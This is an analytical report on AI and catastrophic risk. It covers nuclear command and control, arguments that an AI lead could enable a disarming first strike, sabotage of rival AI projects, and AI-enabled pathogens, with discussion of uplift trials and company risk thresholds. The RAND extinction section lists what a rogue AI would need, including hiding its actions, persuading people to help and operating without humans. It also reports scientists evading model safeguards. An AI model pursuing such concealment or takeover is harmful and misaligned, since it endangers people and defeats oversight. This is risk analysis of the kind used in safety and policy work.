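Governments haven't settled what human control over nuclear weapons means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about the term or about national positions. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the difficulty of defining meaningful human control came up repeatedly at the Vatican meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear-armed states weren't holding any active discussions about how to put human control into practice.

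SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) suggests that future talks could work out how much human control is necessary and set clear red lines. A useful agreement might, for example, require officers to see satellite and radar data separately, or forbid software from recommending nuclear use. Either rule would be much more specific than a promise to keep a human in the loop, but also much harder to negotiate.

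### Firebreaks and the problem of checking

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks about automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for instance, stop launch equipment from accepting an order until two people had each turned a key. This could prevent a software error from launching a missile, but it couldn't help if false information persuaded the two people to turn their keys.

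Horowitz suggests an agreement about accidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy, which might help them convince a rival that an incident was an accident. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. He also notes that the states most likely to want automatic launch, those with vulnerable forces, may refuse to rule it out.

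Checking compliance with restrictions on AI would be very difficult. An inspector can count missiles in silos, but can't tell from outside how much of a command system is automatic. A government that opened its software to inspection would reveal secrets that could help an attacker, and it could install a different version after the inspectors left. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recognises this difficulty and recommends that states also manage the risks by limiting themselves.

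Self-imposed limits make sense even without verification, because a state that keeps unreliable software away from its own launch decisions reduces its own risk of accidental war. But these limits won't reassure a rival that can't see them. Lowering alert levels and moving away from launch on warning, as the Rome Declaration calls for, may be more reassuring, because some of these changes, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, would be easier to inspect than software. They would also give leaders more time to question an AI system's output.

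## Could a large lead in AI make a disarming first strike possible?

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would probably have to combine missile defence with strikes on the rival's weapons and interference with its command system. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could build everything it needed for this before its rival could respond. That seems unlikely against a rival that can see the build-up and has good AI of its own. Smaller or slower nuclear powers have more reason to worry, and fear of such an attack could do a lot of harm even if no country became able to carry one out.

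### Pimpale's argument

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He doesn't think physics rules out any of these. He thinks each has been unachievable so far because doing it on the necessary scale costs too much.

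He argues that AI could change this. He assumes that AI will automate most of the intellectual work in engineering, and that military hardware will then become about ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. He also assumes that the leader will be able to build satellites, interceptors and missiles faster than its rival can respond.

He thinks the attacker's best chance would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers and bombers are at known bases. The attacker would then only have to find the few submarines at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, but leaders would probably need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and order a response.

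Even a surprise attack would take a huge number of weapons. Pimpale draws on a 2006 study by Lieber and Press, which assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets in a hypothetical surprise American attack on Russia. The United States now has about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed, but the United States would presumably want to keep some warheads back for China. Alliances add targets, since a Chinese attack on the United States might also bring Britain and France into the war.

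### How much cheaper could weapons become?

Suppose AI can do a share *s* of the work that goes into a product, and makes that share *k* times cheaper. The product then costs this fraction of its old price:

*C* = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

Even if AI did its share for nothing, a tenfold price cut would require it to take over 90% of the costs.

Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and finance, legal work and other overheads take another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is spent making and launching the products. If AI made research and overheads free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the products by between two thirds and four fifths.

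Pimpale answers that bought components also take a lot of intellectual work to produce. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. The price of defence products also covers extra paperwork and staff with security clearances.

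This makes a tenfold cut more plausible for satellites than the company accounts suggest. But much of the saving would come from making more of them. If designing a component costs $10 million, that adds $100,000 to the price of each one in a run of 100, but only $1,000 in a run of 10,000. A rival that ordered 10,000 decoys would get the same saving without any lead in AI. Once factories make interceptors in huge numbers, materials and machinery account for more of the cost, and AI that can do only cognitive work saves the least on those.

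AI might help more with discovery than with manufacturing. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that a human team might spend a million dollars on one promising new idea for breaking codes, while AI could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. This works for problems whose answers are easy to check, and they include finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among them. That seems right for software that a navy can test on old recordings, but wrong for a new kind of sensor, which somebody has to build and test against a quiet submarine at sea.

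### Building it before the rival responds

The same formula applies to time. If a ten-year programme includes four years of testing, building and launching, no amount of AI design work will get it below four years. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace, and that much manufacturing knowledge is tacit, learned on the job and rarely written down. He allows three to five years for building the missile defences.

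He puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If the lead stayed that size, then seven months into a four-year build-up China would have AI as good as the Americans had at the start. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing a great deal. It might, because better AI speeds up AI research, and because governments could stop the leaks of secrets that now keep companies close together. But he is very uncertain which country would end up ahead.

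The rival would also see much of the build-up. If one rocket could carry 50 of the 100,000 orbiting interceptors that Pimpale imagines, putting them all up in four years would take 500 launches a year. He suggests that an attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data centre, although putting them there would violate the Outer Space Treaty. But he doesn't think an attacker could disguise the interceptors, which he considers the most important part of the plan.

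Noticing the build-up early doesn't help much if the rival can only respond by building new submarines. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Generous and colleagues add that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Quicker options include deploying decoys, putting extra warheads on existing missiles and sending more launchers out of their garrisons.

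### Getting four things right at once

Leave missile defence and the nuclear taboo aside for a moment. The attacker still has to prevent a launch on warning and destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of these requirements, and they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

To be 99% sure of all four, it would need about a 99.75% chance on each.

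The four requirements probably aren't independent. The chance of complete success can be as high as 90% if the failures tend to happen together, but it falls to 60% if no two failures ever coincide, because the four separate 10% risks then add up.

Surprise raises the figure because it helps with several requirements at once. A victim that suspects nothing has its launchers in their garrisons and its leaders unprepared, while a leaked plan would undermine every part of the attack. Using one AI model to find every kind of target has a similar effect, because a flaw in the model could affect all the searches, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Other factors lower the figure by making one requirement easier to meet and another harder. For example, moving submarines closer to the victim's coast shortens its warning, but if the victim notices, it may send its launchers out of their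 garrisons.

These limits assume that each 90% estimate already accounts for the effects of the rest of the attack. A planner who studied each requirement separately might miss how they interfere with each other. If the attack on the submarines began two minutes early and alerted the silo crews, the chance of destroying the silos in time might drop to 50%. If the other three chances stayed at 90% and all four were independent, the whole attack would have about a 36% chance of success.

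Missile defence can make up for some failures. If *m* is the chance that the defences stop everything the victim manages to fire after a failure, the chance that no warhead gets through is about

*P* = 0.66 + 0.34*m*.

Defences with a 50% chance of stopping everything would raise the total chance of success from 66% to 83%. To raise it to 99%, they would need about a 97% chance, which would be hard to achieve against what might be a few dozen missiles and their decoys.

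A government that expects war anyway might accept much less than a 99% chance of success. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 30% chance of being attacked needed only about a 69% chance of success, so 83% would be enough. But a crisis that makes a first strike more tempting also makes it less likely to work, because the rival would probably have seen the crisis coming too and could have sent its launchers out. If that cut the chance of destroying them all from 90% to 50%, the overall chance of success would drop from 83% to about 68%, slightly below what the government needed.

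The attacker could never check these numbers properly, because it couldn't rehearse the attack on the real victim. Even with a perfect replica, it would need about 300 successful rehearsals in a row to be 95% confident that the attack works at least 99% of the time, and the rehearsals would include only the countermeasures it already knew about. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the prospect of vastly superhuman AI seriously, argues that a first strike backed by missile defence could plausibly work, but doubts that a country could be sure enough to try it.

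### When adaptation is too slow

Winter-Levy and Lalwani made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argued that a threatened country has plenty of cheap countermeasures, many of which don't require good AI, and that leaders may hold back from a first strike for political and moral reasons. But they don't rule out dangerous periods, especially if AI improves from below human level to far above it within weeks or months.

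For them, what matters is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries adapt. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens. Suppose the leader needs *A* months to turn a breakthrough into a usable capability, while its rival takes *N* months to notice and another *R* months to respond. The window then lasts

*W* = *N* + *R* − *A*

months, and it never opens if the result is negative.

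A huge satellite and interceptor programme might take 48 months to build. If the rival noticed after 12 months and needed another 24 to respond, its response would be ready a year before the programme was finished.

Better analysis of existing data could be much more dangerous. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through. A new model might find mobile launchers in that data without any new hardware. If the model took six months to put into use, and the rival took two years to notice and another year to respond, the window would last 30 months.

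The rival would still have some protection. Software can't shoot down a missile, and there is probably much less existing data on the positions of quiet submarines than on those of trucks. An attacker relying only on improvements nobody could see would lack the large missile defences that Pimpale considers essential. A careful government could also act as if the breakthrough had already happened, routinely moving its launchers at unpredictable times and mixing them with decoys. It would have to pay for these measures every year without knowing whether they were necessary.

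Political delays may also slow the leading country. Its armed forces would have to test the new system and change their plans, which Winter-Levy expects to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. Restraint is less dependable than countermeasures because it varies from one leader to the next. Countermeasures can deter even a reckless leader, provided that the leader believes they would work.

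Some countries could adapt much faster than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects China to keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay expects Russia's position to weaken over time. The essay considers the smaller nuclear powers the most vulnerable to a disarming strike. On this view, deterrence mainly gives countries time, which helps only those that can improve their forces.

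### Hard problems and better lies

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe two further arguments from Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, against the idea of a disarming strike. The first is that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable, so that even extremely advanced AI couldn't solve them. The second is that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its benefits for surveillance.

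A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could finish. If an attacker is watching 100 vehicles and any of them might be a decoy, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of real and fake. Software doesn't have to check them all, though, and it often finds good answers to problems it could never solve perfectly. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. Still, a good answer may be useless to an attacker that can't risk missing a single launcher.

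Missing information seems a stronger objection than lack of computing power. If a decoy and a real launcher look the same to every sensor, an AI can't tell them apart, however well it reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people guessing whether superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The need for information answers part of this worry. Superintelligence might well invent a sensor nobody has thought of, but it still couldn't use information that its sensors hadn't collected.

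The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed an essay to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is also sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to find hidden forces or build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

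Geist's argument about deception seems right for the contest between a hidden launcher and a satellite, because the hider only has to fool the attacker about one weapon. But an attacker can deceive too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists elaborate AI-generated deceptions that hide a country's intentions among possible superweapons. Such deception would help a country prepare a surprise attack, and it would make it harder for an innocent country to prove that it wasn't preparing one.

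### What fear could do on its own

The countermeasures that keep deterrence working are also part of an arms race. Winter-Levy points out that a missile launcher driving faster to avoid satellites is more likely to crash. Delegating launch authority is also risky.

Suppose each person with launch authority has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ordering a launch by mistake. If a government gives that authority to 100 people instead of one, the annual risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, or about 1% over ten years. A government might accept that risk if it thought a rival was about to destroy its whole command system, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the rival had no such ability.

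Pimpale expects countries to react before anyone has finished building the systems he describes. They might expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, interfere with each other's satellites, or attack the companies and factories behind a rival's AI. These reactions could be dangerous even if he is wrong about first strikes.

Such fears would be hard to calm with facts. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that existing tests measure them poorly. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a country quick to fire in a crisis.

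Pimpale thinks AI could also remove the usual limit on arms races, which is that both sides eventually find them too expensive. If AI keeps making weapons cheaper for only one side, that side has less reason to stop. He suggests limits on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading side would have a reason to agree. That seems too pessimistic. If its rival has put missiles on hair-trigger alert, the leading side is in more danger from accidents and could gain a lot from a treaty that let both sides take their missiles off high alert.

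### Attacking the AI project instead

A country that expected to lose its deterrent might try to stop its rival's AI programme first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The US government also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Suppose a government thinks domination by its rival would be half as bad as a nuclear war. Bombing the rival's data centres would certainly stop its AI project but carry a 20% risk of nuclear war, so the government should bomb them only if it thinks the chance of domination is otherwise above 40%. If a cyberattack worked just as well and carried only a 1% risk, the threshold would be 2%. Sabotage is therefore much more likely than bombing, at least at first.

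Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over AI work that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

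Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would know that an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI would lead its rivals to sabotage the project. They describe escalating steps, starting with spying and then hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

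They think the great powers are already in this situation, because large AI projects are easy to damage. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They also want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

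*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher who criticised the plan with two RAND colleagues, argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious stage at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack.

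The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against missile strikes but weaker against hacking, which Hendrycks and colleagues much prefer. They see it as an advantage that training runs often fail anyway, because this gives a saboteur cover. But a company that blames a failed run on a software bug won't learn that it should slow down. Secret sabotage can therefore delay a project, but it deters the other side only if they realise what is happening.

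Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Because each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them gives the overall chance:

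0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Nuclear weapons are one of his reasons for doubting the first step. If China's arsenal would survive American superintelligence, China has much less to fear and less reason to attack data centres. A secure second-strike capability therefore also helps protect AI projects from sabotage.

A six-month delay is shorter than the seven-month lead that Pimpale gives the United States, and much shorter than the years he thinks a country would need to prepare a first strike. Delay would help mainly if the two countries used it to agree on a slowdown that both could verify.

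### Making the first strike less useful

Goldstein and Salib think governments focus too much on who will win the AI race. They believe the winner won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that if it fails, the world will be in grave danger whoever wins. They want military and AI experts to jointly study whether AI could undermine deterrence.

Goldstein and Salib also describe what a frightened country might do to keep its deterrent, and they call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. It could build a dead hand, a system that automatically launches nuclear weapons unless somebody sends a coded message at regular intervals. If the message were due every week and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time, the chance of an accidental launch within ten years would be about 5%.

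Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. An AI breakthrough that defeated one would be less likely to defeat them all. Preparing them wouldn't require anyone to hand over launch authority, but Generous and colleagues acknowledge that it could start a destabilising arms race.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States make itself harder to hurt, with a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid a disaster on the way to advanced AI and keep its options open afterwards,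 rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be able to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking it and Americans have less reason to panic if somebody does. This conflicts directly with mutual assured AI malfunction, under which Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that no country can safely bid for dominance. Delaney notes that supporters of their plan might even choose not to give data centres the strongest cybersecurity.

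Protecting data centres against attack seems the safer choice if both countries do it, because neither then has to act quickly. Weak security also exposes a data centre to everyone else, including criminals who want to steal the model. But if only the leader protects its data centres, the laggard may decide it has to attack before the work is finished. The leader could reduce that fear by also limiting the interceptors and surveillance satellites that a first strike would need, because the laggard can count those from the ground.

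## Could AI-enabled pathogens threaten whole populations?

AI might threaten a whole population without affecting anyone's nuclear weapons, by helping somebody create and spread a disease. There is some evidence that AI could make a deadly epidemic more likely. There is much less evidence that it could help cause one that kills most of humanity. People often merge four separate claims:

- AI helps a novice obtain a pathogen that already exists.
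- AI helps a skilled group work faster or with fewer specialists.
- AI helps somebody design a pathogen worse than any in nature.
- The resulting disease kills a large share of humanity.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a chatbot taught a beginner to grow a known virus, that wouldn't show that anyone could design a worse one. A newly designed virus might spread poorly or make nobody ill.

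### How far an epidemic could spread

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If nothing slows the disease down, the share of the population that eventually catches it, *z*, satisfies the final-size equation:

*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*R*₀*z*).

If a share *z* of the population eventually catches the disease, the average person has *R*₀*z* encounters over the whole epidemic that could infect them. If those encounters happen at random, the chance of having none is *e*^(−*R*₀*z*), which must equal the share of people who never catch the disease, 1 − *z*.

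If each case infects three others, about 94% of people eventually catch the disease. If it killed 1% of those infected, it would kill about 77 million of the world's 8.2 billion people.

| People each case infects | Share who catch it | Deaths if 1% of cases are fatal | People who never catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 48 million | 3.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 65 million | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 77 million | 490 million |
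| 5 | 99% | 81 million | 57 million |

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3% of the world's population. The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19, or about 0.2%. The hypothetical 77 million deaths would be about 0.9%, which is more deaths than in the 1918 pandemic but a smaller share of humanity. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in a few years, and Europe still recovered.

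Even if the disease in the example killed everyone who caught it, about 490 million people would never catch it, so it could be the worst disaster in history and still leave humanity far from extinction. The equation also assumes that people keep mixing as usual, which they wouldn't do if every case were fatal. On the other hand, it leaves out people who would die because hospitals, farms or power stations had stopped working.

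### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on novices comes from a laboratory experiment in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

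Half of the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use.

The researchers wanted to measure uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than with other available tools. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

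AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of its members learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis only after so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight.

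Some of the models' answers were wrong, especially about genetic sequences, and a beginner can't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone do them.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had assumed about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the three central tasks, the results are compatible with AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

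The experiment also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire materials, and never had to join the tasks into one project, so passing would not have shown that someone could make a dangerous virus. But the models they used are now several generations old, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of newer ones. The trial is good evidence that AI did not greatly help novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence about how much it helps them today.

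### How AI companies rate their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It called the judgement about CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same two thresholds in July and, "with some uncertainty", did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September.

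The company is therefore fairly confident that its best models could help a novice with a known weapon, and less confident that they couldn't replace an expert working on a new one. The CB-1 finding is consistent with the laboratory trial because it concerns newer models, and because helping someone meaningfully is a much lower standard than enabling them to complete the whole job.

MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, questions how Anthropic reached its conclusion about CB-2. According to MCNAIR, most of the case rests on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a good sense of its own reliability. A model can do badly in such an exercise because the testers didn't know how to get its best work. Automated tests are easier to repeat, but the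 newest one MCNAIR could find for this threshold dated from May.

OpenAI's two levels are similar. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes a "High" model as one that can substantially help novices create or obtain dangerous weapons, and a "Critical" model as one that can substantially help experts develop new threats. OpenAI first applied the High rating in biology to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating therefore reflects OpenAI's judgment that the possibility was serious enough to justify stronger safeguards, rather than a measurement of the danger.

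Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of biological safeguards, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI was advancing very fast in biology but "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

### Why skilled groups have failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and several trained scientists when it tried to develop biological weapons in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, those weapons killed nobody, though the cult killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leaders had given important scientific work to members they trusted, who were not always the most qualified.

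The Soviet Union got much further, but its programme employed tens of thousands of people over about two decades. In 1979 an accidental leak of anthrax from one of its facilities killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Secrecy also hinders science, because it stops specialists from talking to each other and learning from each other's mistakes.

Both cases suggest that, besides knowing what to do, a group has to coordinate many kinds of expert, recognise its own errors and avoid killing its own staff. AI could help with some of this by answering questions that would otherwise need another specialist. It would help less if the group's leader ignored good advice or its equipment was poor.

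Some professional scientists have already tried to use AI for worrying research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could aid weapons development, and the company banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the people involved "working scientists" and didn't claim that they intended harm.

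In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects experts' conflicting views of what the cases meant. The virologist Marc Eloit hadn't seen any example that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence, said nobody could tell from the report whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw no sign of an imminent attack but was very worried about AI accelerating advanced biology while the drug supply and public health institutions remained fragile.

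Wain-Hobson himself finds it suspicious that the researchers hid their identities and got around the safeguards. That is a fair reason to investigate them. But according to the Congressional Research Service, some of the safeguards they evaded block users in certain parts of the world, so a scientist with an ordinary project might also have lied about their identity or location.

All five cases involved people using AI as a tool. The Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

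### Designing something worse than nature

Biological design tools matter here as well as chatbots. These tools are models trained on data such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and scientists use them to propose new molecules. The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed how much these tools could add to the danger in three areas.

The tools could already design toxins, but the committee expected the harm to stay local because toxins don't spread from person to person. It thought that AI might predict some specific features needed to make an existing pathogen more harmful, but that researchers had too little data to model how those features interact in an infection. It found no tool that could design a whole new virus, and knew of no dataset that could train such a tool.

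The finding about new viruses is already partly out of date. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to write complete genomes, and 16 of their designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not humans, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out.

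A laboratory can quickly check whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish and use the result to improve the next design. But nobody can fully test how a new disease would spread through human society without causing an epidemic, and animal experiments and computer models can only partly substitute for such a test. A designer would therefore have far less feedback about spread between people than about almost anything else in biology.

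The National Academies also stressed that somebody has to physically produce and test whatever a computer designs, though they thought automated laboratories might eventually make this easier. They advised monitoring data as well as models, because good data usually has to exist before a model can learn from it. For example, if researchers assembled a dataset that reliably linked viral sequences to how diseases spread, the National Academies said the government should then check whether models could use it to design new threats.

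AI designed working bacterial viruses, which are relatively simple, sooner than the committee's report might have suggested. That doesn't show it can design a virus that causes disease in people, let alone one both more contagious and more deadly than anything in nature.

### What experts expect

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

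If those annual risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. That would be a large increase in risk. But 100,000 deaths is less than 1% of the death toll from COVID-19, so these forecasts are not evidence that AI could help kill most of humanity.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a lone attacker. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. If all the extra deaths come from extra epidemics, each of those epidemics kills about 1.4 million people on average.

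The laboratory trial can't confirm or rule out that 10-point increase. Its central estimate was a slight decrease, but the range extended to an increase of almost 11 points. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a 10-point rise in the trial would have meant a smaller rise in the share of people who could complete the whole process.

Forecasters also have a mixed record on this subject. Hong and colleagues report that specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% in the trial without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both the novices and the AI. That is a reason to be a little sceptical of predictions that AI will make novices dangerous, though one experiment can't show whether the same people are wrong about epidemics.

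Estimates of extinction risk differ much more widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biological risk expert put a 1% chance on engineered pathogens causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record at predicting world events, put it at 0.01%. The two groups were much closer on a catastrophe that would kill over a tenth of humanity, at 3% and 0.8%, so they seem to disagree more about whether anyone would survive such a pandemic than about whether one could happen.

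### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 three RAND researchers studied whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove this using scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

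The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They concluded that huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, although it was unclear how much AI would contribute.

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the RAND team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, so something would have to reach and kill them afterwards. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility," according to their report, as quoted in The Sociable's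 *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

They found that an AI system would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last requirement is especially hard to meet. A pandemic that killed most people would also kill the people who run the power stations and data centres, and the AI would still have to find and kill the survivors.

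This list fits an AI system acting on its own better than a group of people using AI. A cult that wanted to end humanity would already have the goal and could do some of the physical work, but it would still have to complete its plan as the society it depended on collapsed. RAND's test was also extremely strict. A disease that killed 90% of humanity would not meet it, and that would not reassure a government trying to protect its people.

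### The case for taking extinction seriously

Natural diseases don't evolve to kill as many people as possible, so history may be a poor guide to what someone could do deliberately. People who take the risk of extinction seriously also point out that an attacker could use several pathogens at once.

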